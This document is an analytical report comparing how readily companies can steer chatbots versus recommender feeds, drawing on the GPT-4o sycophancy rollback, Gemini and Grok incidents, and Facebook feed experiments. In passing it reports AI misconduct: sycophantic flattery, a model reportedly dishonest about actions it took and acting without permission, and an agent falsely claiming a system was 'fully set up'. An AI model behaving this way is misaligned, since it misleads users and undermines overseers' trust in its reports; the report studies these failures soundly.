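# Whether readable individual outputs make chatbots easier to steer than recommender feeds

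## The two systems and the two arguments

A recommender feed is a stream of posts or videos that a program arranges for each user, based on predictions of how that user will react. The main pages of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) are recommender feeds. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers a user's messages with text that it composes. Both kinds of system sometimes behave in ways their makers did not want. Feeds have promoted angry and misleading posts, and chatbots have flattered users and praised their bad decisions.

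Steering a system means making it behave as the company that runs it intends. One reason to think chatbots are easier to steer than feeds is that anyone can read a chatbot's answer and see that it is bad, whereas much of the harm people attribute to feeds appears only when researchers compare many users. How much that difference matters depends on how each system produces what the user sees.

### How a feed puts posts in order

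*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the company's public code to trace the four stages that run when someone opens the For You page. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models rank the posts by estimating how the user would react to each one. Filters, some applied before the ranking and some after, remove posts that are too old, already seen or marked as unsafe. The software then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and assembles the page.

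The ranking itself comes down to a short sum, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write for X in this form:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way, such as liking it or replying. Each w is a ranking weight, the number of points the company gives to that reaction. The post with the highest S goes to the top. Facebook (2021) gives the same formula for its News Feed, using the example of an imaginary user, Juan, who is more likely to "like" a friend's running video than an article, but more likely to share the article. Which post ranks higher therefore depends on the weights, which Facebook bases on surveys that ask people which interactions they find meaningful. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) reports that on the scale Facebook drew up for 2018, a like earned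 1 point and a substantial comment 30.

Suppose X is ranking two posts for one user, a holiday photograph and a provocative question about parking. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights come from X: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, and either 13.5 (the 2023 weight) or 5 (the weight the company published in August 2026) for a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
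|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Question about parking | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.40 |

With the old weight, the parking question ranks above the photograph because predicted replies alone add 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.675 points to its score. The photograph ranks higher with the new weight, and the order switches at a reply weight of about 8.3, even though the posts and the user are the same.

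The weights in X's formula multiply predictions, though people often mistake them for points awarded for reactions that have already happened. The unsigned blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rebuts a popular claim that one report to the moderators cancels 468 likes. That number comes from dividing X's weight for a report, 234 points against the post, by its weight for a like, 0.5. The formula multiplies the report weight by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports. That chance is usually tiny, so the weight has to be large to have any effect.

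Li and Gao call the predictions a forecasting task and the weights a judgement that the platform can easily change. An engineer can edit a weight and change the next page, but the effect on the feed as a whole is much harder to predict. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. In the simulation, X's real 2026 change of weights barely altered the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old order and the new. It also left the balance of exposure between low- and high-credibility sources statistically unchanged. About three quarters of the 2,083 other sets of weights they tried shifted exposure towards low-credibility sources. A simulation of a rebuilt system is some way from the real one, but the results are a reason not to assume that anyone knows what a change of weights will do.

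The live system has more settings than the example. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predicted reactions and five adjustments after the sum, including a 25% cut for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The settings also change. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an analyst who follows the public code, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 by December. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is also developing models that better predict viewing time and whether a user will finish reading.

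### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so the company trains it further in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI collects ideal responses to a broad range of requests, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to produce similar ones. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, reward signals score the responses, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits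 the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

The arithmetic can look much like a feed's. Imagine that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and that training uses only two signals, one for quality and one for how much users tend to like an answer. A frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for liking; a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward, the frank reply wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If it counts for 40%, flattery wins by 0.74 to 0.60. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

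In a feed, the software uses the new weight to compute a fresh sum for every page, so an engineer can restore the old sum by restoring the old weight. A chatbot's reward weights are used only during training, when they alter the model's parameters. The same parameters produce its answers about business plans, medicine and poetry, so a push towards flattery in one subject may also turn up in another. To correct the push, the company has to train the model again or go back to an earlier version, known as a rollback, because editing the reward weight afterwards does not change the trained model.

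A company can steer a chatbot more quickly by changing its system prompt, the instructions in ordinary language that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The change requires no training and affects new answers at once. OpenAI made such a change as an overnight stopgap in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

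Before a release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through fixed sets of test questions and safety evaluations, and staff spend time talking to it. The company then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model, and compares the results with those for the existing one on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Feed companies also run A/B tests. Facebook, for example, tried several strengths of its 2018 formula on subsets of users before launch. An A/B test reduces thousands of sessions to a few averages, which can show that people liked a set of answers but not that the answers were bad for them. A chatbot company therefore has the same statistical tools as a feed company, with the same limitations, but it also has text that people can read.

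### What the two media show their users

Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared generative AI and social media feature by feature, using common chatbots and social platforms as her cases. A chatbot usually serves one person at a time, presents a single output and waits for the next request. A social platform connects users to one another and keeps supplying content for as long as they stay. The single output makes a chatbot's failure easy to recognise, but nobody else sees the failure unless the user shares it.

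Social platforms also moderate differently from chatbots. They mostly act after a post has appeared, and people can see when a post is removed or an account is banned. A chatbot's maker builds most of the moderation into the model, before the user receives anything, and the model may avoid a subject without giving a reason. This makes chatbot moderation harder to inspect, because a reader can see what an answer contains but can't easily tell what training has kept out of it. Appel classes both media as black boxes whose decisions are opaque to users and often to experts, and she considers most of their differences to be matters of degree for the purposes of regulation.

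A single bad output also counts for more against a chatbot's maker than against a social media company. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports an argument by the data editor of the Financial Times that social media companies can blame content on their users, while AI companies are responsible for their models' errors. When an ugly post appears in a feed, someone else wrote it and the company chose where to rank it, and one screenshot is poor evidence that the ranking was wrong.

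The two systems have begun to overlap. Bekavac and Mayer found that X now uses Grok, its own language model, to moderate, label and rank posts, but has not published the model's prompts or parameters. They list 13 points at which the public code depends on something X has not released. Meta is also merging language models with its recommendation systems. Feeds may therefore take on some of a chatbot's unpredictability without producing answers that people can read.

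### The four parts of steering

To steer a system, a company has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, reverse the failure and foresee the next one. A company that can do one of these may still fail at the others.

A small repair at X in July 2026 shows the first three. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the algorithm had been missing data on mutual follows. He said that users therefore saw fewer friends among their replies and the section felt "more like a battleground". Users could notice the hostile feel, the diagnosis was the missing data, and the repair was to add it. Foresight would have meant knowing what the gap would do before users met it. The case also shows that some faults in a feed can be noticed without statistics. A user could have sensed this one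 from a page of replies, but could hardly have worked out its cause.

Whether a company can steer its product is a separate question from whether it wants to. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, calls sycophancy "a design decision by the companies". Jasmine Sun, in a 2025 essay on jasmi.news, attributes the trouble with GPT-4o to a conflict between safety and product goals, since OpenAI could make the model less obsequious "and eventually did". If a company wants a flattering chatbot and gets one, its steering has worked. Brady and Finkel (2026), in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, argue that in both media the important factor is whether the business depends on its users' attention, not which technology it uses. But they also describe political polarisation as an unintended result of the platforms, and an unintended result is, strictly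 speaking, a failure of steering. OpenAI likewise describes the behaviour of its April update as unintended.

### The argument for chatbots

The case that readable outputs make chatbots easier to steer runs as follows.

1. A reader can recognise a chatbot's failures from single outputs.
2. People find readable failures fast.
3. A company can quickly reverse a failure that it finds fast.
4. Therefore chatbots are easier to steer than recommender feeds.

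This report uses the GPT-4o episode to test whether one transcript, the written record of a conversation, is enough to expose a failure, and how long the discovery takes. It uses harms that build up over many conversations to test how far the claim about single outputs extends, because a transcript may look harmless when the pattern is not. The conclusion compares chatbots with feeds, so it also depends on a premise missing from the list, that the failures of feeds are slow to find. The report checks that premise against the research record on Facebook and other platforms.

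The argument seems weakest in the step from finding a fault to reversing it. A company may know exactly what its chatbot is doing wrong and still lack a good earlier version to return to, or hesitate because many users like the fault. A feed company can restore an old weight very quickly once it decides to. The histories of repairs show whether early discovery or something else determines how quickly faults are fixed. The argument also leaves out diagnosis. A bad answer is evidence that something went wrong, but the cause could be any of several changes in the same update.

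### The objection

Against this stands an argument about how post-training behaves.

1. A change in post-training spreads beyond its target in ways that the company cannot predict.
2. The company therefore detects the side effects only after release.
3. Therefore the speed of a repair does not show foresight.

OpenAI concedes part of this in its account of the April update, where it writes, "We can't predict every issue," and adds that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone. To test whether changes spread, researchers train a model on narrow, flawed data and then examine its behaviour elsewhere. They also try to forecast side effects from the training data, which tests whether these effects are unpredictable or companies have merely not been predicting them.

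A side effect of training that a company cannot predict will not necessarily go undetected until release, because the company can examine the finished model first. OpenAI's staff did so in April 2025, and some of them felt that the model was slightly off. Catching a side effect at this stage protects users from it, and readable outputs help with this as much as they help after release.

Both arguments could be right except in their conclusions. Chatbot companies might notice and reverse failures quickly but have little idea what their next update will do. Because predicting the effects of a change is also part of steering, "easier to steer" would then be an overstatement. This would not show that feeds are easier to steer, however. Most of the alternative weights in Li and Gao's simulation shifted exposure towards low-credibility sources, which suggests that the effects of adjusting a feed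 are also hard to predict. If prediction is poor for both systems, chatbots could still be easier to steer if their failures are found and fixed faster.

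## How a single transcript exposes a chatbot failure

A chatbot usually serves one person at a time, so a bad answer stays private until that person recognises it and shares it, or someone at the company reads the conversation. With millions of users, one failure can be exposed within hours, while a much more common one can go unreported for weeks.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Let N be the number of conversations a chatbot has in a day, p the share of them that fail in some particular way, and q the share of those failures that someone recognises and posts in public. The expected number of posts is then Npq a day. If every conversation has the same small chance pq of leading to a post, independently of the others, the chance of no post in a day is (1 − pq)ᴺ, which is very close to exp(−Npq). Over t days it is

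P(no post) = exp(−Npqt)

and the average wait for a first post is 1/(Npq) days.

For a leading chatbot, 100 million is a realistic value for N. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from April 2025, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Even if each person has only one conversation a week, that is about 71 million conversations a day. The two failures below are invented.

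| | Rare but glaring failure | Common but subtle failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, p | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Share recognised and posted, q | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failed conversations a day | 100 | 1 million |
| Expected posts | 1 a day | 1 every ten days |
| Chance of no post in a week | 0.09% | 50% |
| Average number of failures up to the first post | 100 | 10 million |

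The subtle failure is 10,000 times more common, but the public takes ten times as long to hear about it. The bottom row depends only on q, because the average number of failures up to the first post is 1/q. With more users, the first post appears sooner, but no fewer people get a bad answer before it does.

The same calculation shows why a small trial may reveal little. If a company gives a new model to 1% of its users, N falls to 1 million and the average wait for a post about the glaring failure grows from one day to 100. Staff who read 1,000 test answers have only a 0.1% chance of seeing that failure. They should see the subtle one about ten times, so their difficulty is recognising it. Careful reading before launch is therefore a good way to find common failures, but rare ones that anybody would recognise are more likely to be found through mass use.

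Conversations are not actually independent, because when a post attracts attention, other people look for the same fault, which raises q after the first post. But q can be close to zero from the start if users do not notice the failure or the conversation is too private to publish.

### What a screenshot proves

A genuine screenshot proves that a failure exists, but not how often it happens. Either failure in the table could lead to one post a day on the same website, and from that a reader can work out only the product pq, not p. The company can estimate p by sampling its own records. In 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, it should find about 100 cases of the subtle failure and most likely none of the glaring one.

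A small case from August 2026 shows how easily a few examples of a behavior can be reported as a trend. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, Graham Barlow describes a chat about a television series in which ChatGPT swore before he did. Colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads. These reports are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes swears unprompted, but weak evidence that it had started to swear a lot more, since people who noticed no change had no reason to start a thread.

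*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "instance-based" auditing, in which a single output can show the problem, from "comparison-based" auditing, which requires comparing many outputs. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people as "gorillas", the people who complained did not need to show how often this happened, because they thought the app should never do it. The researcher Latanya Sweeney found that a web search for her own name brought up advertisements about arrest records. To find out whether the advertisements discriminated, she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically.

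A single transcript can show some chatbot failures but not others. If a chatbot praises a user for a dangerous decision, the transcript is enough to show the failure. Showing that an update made the chatbot more flattering requires comparing two versions, although a user who knows the old one well may make that comparison from memory.

A failure is easiest to recognise when the reader has a standard to judge it by. One user noticed that Google Translate had turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Anyone who knew both languages could see the mistake. Mistakes in tax advice or in a summary of a document the user hasn't read are harder to spot, because users often ask for this help when they can't check the answer.

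A transcript is also more useful if other people can repeat the failure it shows. If a journalist's prompt fails half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of producing at least one failure, however rarely ordinary users type that prompt. If the failure instead occurs at random in 1 in 100 conversations, five attempts have only a 5% chance of reproducing it.

In August 2026, the chatbot Grok gave some users whole paragraphs of gibberish. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, says that complaints flooded Grok's Reddit community but that TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault. Grok's account on X called it a rare, temporary glitch and pointed out that the official status page showed no incident. Anyone could see that these answers were broken, but outsiders could not check how many people were affected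 or whether the fault had gone.

The best-known case that Shen and colleagues studied was strong because users repeated the test. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a wide picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only him, the lighter-skinned of the two. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, the user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, and promised to rely less on the model and give users more control.

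Even a repeatable failure may not attract wide attention. In January 2019 the same software cropped the heads of two women, but not those of two men, out of a picture in a news site's tweet. Few people took up the complaint, though the user who raised it had about as many followers as the one who began the 2020 case. Shen and colleagues leave open why the responses differed, but suggest that the later case gave people a test they could copy and vary, and that the Black Lives Matter movement had made them more alert to racial bias.

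Publicity is also a poor guide to whether a complaint is right. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. The accusation led to almost 700 lawsuits and wide coverage but no proof. Guests on Booking.com showed that the site turned the lowest possible marks for a hotel into a score of 2.5 out of 10, but hardly anyone outside the site heard about it. Booking.com eventually changed the minimum to 1.

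### ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes that OpenAI had tested one by one. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

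OpenAI's fixed tests before launch, including those of the model's behaviour, generally had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and the users the model flattered were not malicious.

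The expert testers who had misgivings about the model mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' misgivings should outweigh favourable numbers. It launched the model and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
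| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

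Users had the full update for about two days before the stopgap and about four before the rollback finished. During that time, ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The A/B test missed this partly because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. If ChatGPT encouraged a user to quit a job in anger and the user pressed thumbs-up, the test recorded a success. A larger test would only have measured the same approval more precisely, but someone who read the conversation could see the problem.

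By reading individual outputs, testers thus caught before launch what the averages had missed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results "overrule those vibe checks", the company's nickname for hands-on testing. But he was writing in hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. If that happens at most launches, their unease is a weak warning.

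It is also somewhat unclear how much public posts contributed after launch. OpenAI thanked everyone who had "spoken up about this", but wrote in its longer account that staff also studied early use and internal signals. The quick discovery fits the idea that readable answers expose failures fast, but it does not show that screenshots alone would have caused the rollback, or that OpenAI would have missed the problem without them.

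After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. In September 2026 it cancelled a release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model, planned for October, had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The article does not connect the cancellation with the 2025 promises, but this time the company let bad behaviour outweigh improvements elsewhere.

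A false report about an action is harder to catch from a conversation than flattery is. If a model writes that it has backed up a user's files, the sentence looks the same whether or not the backup exists. The reader has to check for the backup itself or look at a record of what the model did.

### Gemini, Grok and Google Earth

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people on 1 February 2024. About three weeks later, users began sharing historical scenes in which Gemini had shown people with the wrong ethnicity, such as German soldiers of the 1940s as Black or Asian. Google acknowledged the inaccuracies on 21 February and paused the feature the next day. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range.

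These pictures were easy to recognise as wrong, and anybody with access to Gemini could try the same prompts. Google acted within about a day of acknowledging the problem, but by then Gemini's image feature had been out for three weeks. If the fault was there at launch, it went largely unnoticed for most of that time, perhaps because few people had asked for historical scenes.

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 came to light faster. Grok replies to users publicly through an account on X, and on 8 July some of its replies praised Hitler. Its maker, xAI, suspended the account's replies the same day. In an apology on 12 July, the company said that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours and that the fault lay in code outside the underlying language model. Nobody had to take a screenshot to expose the failure, because the replies were already public. Here, q depended almost entirely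 on whether a reader recognised what was wrong.

The closest case from 2026 involves an image generator, not a chatbot. On 30 July, Google announced that Google Earth users could alter views of real places with Nano Banana 2, part of its Gemini family. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google withdrew the feature the next day, saying it had seen "people sharing screenshots of generated imagery that appear to violate our policies". The feature had been available for less than a day, according to *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (Bonifacic, 2026).

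Google did not describe the offending images. *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (Combs, 2026) gives an example from a critic, the online research expert Henk van Ess, who had used the tool to add a nonexistent nuclear reactor to a satellite image. The tool did what its user asked, so the failure was in offering it without stronger limits. The case is still evidence about how failures get noticed, since Google named shared screenshots as a reason for withdrawing the tool.

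| System | What people could see | Time from release to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 | Historical figures of the wrong ethnicity | Three weeks |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and encouragement of rash decisions | Two days to the prompt change and four to the completed rollback, counted from full release |
| Grok's replies on X, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler | About 16 hours |
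| Google Earth's image generator, July 2026 | Altered views of real places | Less than a day |

Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, adds a photo tool on Instagram that Meta withdrew after a week. The average of the times in these cases would be a poor guide to what is typical, because such a list includes only failures that someone has exposed, and quick withdrawals make memorable stories. The subtle failure in the first table would be missing from any such list until someone posted it.

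A failure that people can recognise from individual outputs, without statistics, can still last for months after it becomes public. The technology blog Techdirt recounts how, in the winter of 2025–26, Grok produced images that undressed real people, including children, without their consent. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, at first joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, but later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the service.

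### Users as auditors

Researchers had begun to study this kind of discovery before ChatGPT existed. Shen and colleagues call it everyday algorithm auditing, in which people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it for ordinary purposes. They identified four phases from 15 cases, four of which they examined closely. Someone comes across a problem, tells others, and tests possible explanations with or without their help. The company may then change the system, but many audits stop before this last phase.

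Users find problems that professional testers miss because users bring different backgrounds and uses to a system. One product team spent many months removing racial and gender bias from software that describes images. After launch, users reported that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", which the team's tests had not revealed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, designed to learn from conversations on Twitter, began posting racist and misogynistic messages within 24 hours because people talked to it in ways its developers had not foreseen.

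*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) likewise reports that users quickly detect serious problems that expert audits overlook, but it cites Shen and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Shen and colleagues also chose cases in which users had found a problem, so their study shows that ordinary users can find problems a formal audit misses, but not how often they do, or how many failures both groups miss.

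By 2026 researchers were looking for such reports automatically. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harms from AI. The model summarised each one and sorted the results into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, which it built from the posts instead of an expert list. A post could belong to several categories. The most common was general frustration, at 45% of the posts, followed by false or inaccurate output at 16% and psychological distress at 14%.

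The method picked up some changes within days of the event. Reddit posts mourning the loss of an AI companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Rowe and colleagues contrast this speed with lists of AI risks that experts take months or years to revise. However, they matched these peaks to known events after the fact, and OpenAI already knew about the withdrawals. To detect unknown failures, a system would have to distinguish a small new rise in complaints from ordinary variation.

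The model also makes sorting errors. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted as reports of harm and 50 it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70% were correctly classified, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts in the full collection were not reports of harm. The paper states that the model found 97% of the true reports, but that figure comes from the balanced sample, where the model had wrongly rejected one post out of 50. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by up to nine to one, so the same error rate could mean as many as 100,000 missed reports. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the model may well miss more than 3% of true reports.

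The collection excluded all comments and any post shorter than 50 words. It would therefore have missed a screenshot with a one-line caption, perhaps the most natural way to expose a chatbot. According to the paper, Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the posts may leave out problems that affect other people. Complaints may also rise without failures becoming more common, because more people are using chatbots or because news coverage has taught them what to look for.

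Some users also cannot tell that anything has failed. Rowe and colleagues quote a user who was told repeatedly by an AI agent that a system was "fully set up", and who discovered only by testing it that it had no backend. A user who trusted the agent and skipped the test would have had nothing to report until something else went wrong.

The largest gap is in harms to society. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks from MIT. Their categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. Over 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and people can rarely trace a change in a whole society to one product.

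Users of feeds run into this difficulty even when they are the ones harmed. In 2019 a group of YouTubers suspected that the site's software was denying advertising income to videos on LGBTQ+ subjects. No single video could confirm or rule this out, so these ordinary users had to audit the software by comparison, collecting keywords, trying new examples and checking one another's results.

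## How harms of recommender feeds are established

Someone scrolling through a feed may find nothing wrong with any single post. Harmful feeds usually do harm by showing some kinds of post more often than the user would otherwise have seen them. An observer can't recognise this from the screen alone, because it doesn't show what would otherwise have appeared.

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, which showed only accounts the user followed, newest first. In 2023, the researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. That is a difference of two or three posts in 100, and the number varies by three or four from one batch of 100 to the next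 by chance alone. No single volunteer could have detected the difference, but the researchers could because they had more than a quarter of a million posts.

Some differences are much larger. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds but only 11.3% of the algorithmic ones. A patient user could notice this by switching between the two and counting, but could not tell from the count whether anyone was worse off.

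Audits of recommender systems have the same limit. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8%*, pooled 151 audits of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and other services and found that roughly 8–10% of recommendations were "bad", meaning potentially harmful, but made no claim about how much harm followed. A misleading health video counts as one bad recommendation whether or not the viewer believes it.

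Asking users doesn't establish whether feeds harm them either. Hilbert and colleagues describe a leaked Facebook study with the headline that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The same chart showed that 37% said it made them feel better. Neither number shows how these teenagers would have felt without Instagram. Researchers need a comparison group to find that out.

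### How many users a comparison needs

The standard experiment is an A/B test, in which researchers randomly assign people to one of two feeds and later compare the groups' averages on some outcome, such as a well-being score. The averages will differ a little even if the feeds have identical effects, because people differ for many other reasons. The groups must therefore be large enough to distinguish a real effect from these chance differences.

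Let d be the effect of the feed divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. With n users in each group, the difference between the two averages has a typical chance error of √(2/n) on this scale. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 times this error, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no effect. For an 80% chance of passing that test (known as 80% power), the true effect has to be larger by another 0.84 errors, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8√(2/n) and solving for n gives

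n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations therefore requires 16/0.0025 = 6,400 users in each group. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many.

For an outcome that a person either has or doesn't have, such as an eating disorder, the spread depends on how common the outcome is. If p is the average of the two groups' rates, the rule becomes

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / (difference between the rates)²

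To detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, researchers need 16 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 / 0.001², or about 166,000 users per group.

| True effect of the feed | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 400 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 |
| 0.03 standard deviations | 17,800 |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 160,000 |
| Rise from 1.0% to 1.1% | 166,000 |
| Rise from 0.10% to 0.11% | 1.7 million |

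Most academics can't recruit this many people, but a platform can. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), 231 million adults in the United States used Facebook every month in the second half of 2020. One per cent of them would be enough for a group in any row of the table. Small effects also matter at this scale, since a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% among all those users would mean 231,000 more people with the disorder.

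Even if a platform has enough users for an experiment, it can be hard to establish that its feed causes harm. The harm may take longer to develop than the experiment lasts, or the survey may be a poor measure of it. Users assigned to different feeds also affect one another, which makes the effects of the feeds harder to compare. Researchers outside the company can rarely assign feeds or see the full data. All four problems occur in the main experiments.

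### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments together. One of these, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved consenting users of both platforms to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, political knowledge and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one) did not measurably change.

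Princeton SPIA (2023) describes a companion experiment in which the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users, again for three months. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the idea that Facebook polarises people by surrounding them with others who agree. They assigned half of 23,377 users to a control group, and for the other half they lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The average user in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the average treated user saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Treated users also saw slightly less uncivil content, and became more likely to react to the like-minded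 posts that still reached them. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably.

A shortage of users can't explain that result. By the simple rule, an experiment with groups of about 11,700 can detect an effect as small as 0.037 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues report that they could have detected an effect of 0.019 on affective polarisation. The improvement probably comes from adjusting for participants' answers from before the experiment, which removes much of the variation between people.

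Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the experiments with null results tested a very small dose. He writes that they cut one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, but not that of the person's friends and family, and that they took place after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure. An effect just under 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the experiments to rule out, might then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. American affective polarisation rose by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

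The multiplier is a rough guess, and Cunningham himself doubts that social media explains most of the rise. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. The experiments do not rule out a large cumulative effect, and the best evidence against one comes from these trends.

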